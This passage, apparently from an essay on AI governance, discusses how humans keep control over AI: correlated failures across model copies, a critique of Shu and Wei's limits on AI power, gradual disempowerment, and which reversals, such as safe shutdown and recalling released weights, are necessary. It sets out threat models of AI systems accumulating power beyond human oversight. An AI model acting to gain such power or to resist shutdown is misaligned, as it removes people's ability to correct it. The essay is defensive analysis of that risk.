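If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, a system that takes a million actions has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. Copies of the same model may not fail independently, since they can all make the same mistake at the same moment. For the same average error rate, disasters would then be less frequent but larger.

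Shu and Wei present a theorem that their limits keep the most control in human hands. Their proof is less convincing than the limits themselves, because they assert that the limits hold AI's control below that of human institutions without deriving this from the limits. The limit on expansion also restricts only its speed, not its total size, so a system that gains a little power every year could eventually gain any amount.

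Limits on single decisions would not stop gradual disempowerment by themselves, because each of the small decisions behind it is easy to reverse and would fall outside the limits. Such limits work best against sudden, recognisable disasters. For slower changes, someone has to keep track of the combined effect of many decisions.

### Which reversals are necessary?

Four seem necessary, because no other safeguard can do their job:

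- Stopping a harmful system safely. Every other remedy takes time, and the harm continues until the system stops.
- Taking back the authority to decide. An institution that can't change who makes a decision can't order most of the other reversals, and people lose their ability to choose new goals.
- Putting something else in the place of AI that does essential work. Another AI system will do for most faults. For a fault that all models share, each service needs enough practising experts to keep a basic version running and train others.
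- Leaving together. People need some institution that can order a joint exit, include the important competitors and keep enforcing it, or each of them may be free to leave a system that all of them are stuck with.

Other safeguards can replace some reversals, at least in part:

- Recalling released weights. Tests before release, rules for hosting companies and better defences can reduce the harm. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the safeguards have to work before its release, because better defences may come too late.
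- Withdrawing dangerous knowledge. Inspectors can monitor the materials, factories and chips that people need to use it, for as long as the danger lasts.
- Undoing wrong decisions. Money can make up for a missed payment but not for a death, so a person with time to examine the case should authorise decisions that nobody could put right.
- Making employers and governments depend on human work again. Votes, legal rights and shared ownership might give people enough influence without it. This is the least secure replacement here, since no state has yet needed hardly any of its people and still answered to them. Until one has, it would be wise to keep people in the jobs that enforce the law.

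Control can do without the rest:

- Returning to life as it was before AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a civilisation recovering from a catastrophe need not rebuild today's institutions or technologies. It needs enough capacity for a viable future.
- Recovering every old skill or returning to the original supplier, as long as something else does the job and people could replace that too.
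- Guaranteeing that a reversal will last for ever. People need enough warning to respond if someone breaks it, and they may one day have good reason to end it themselves.
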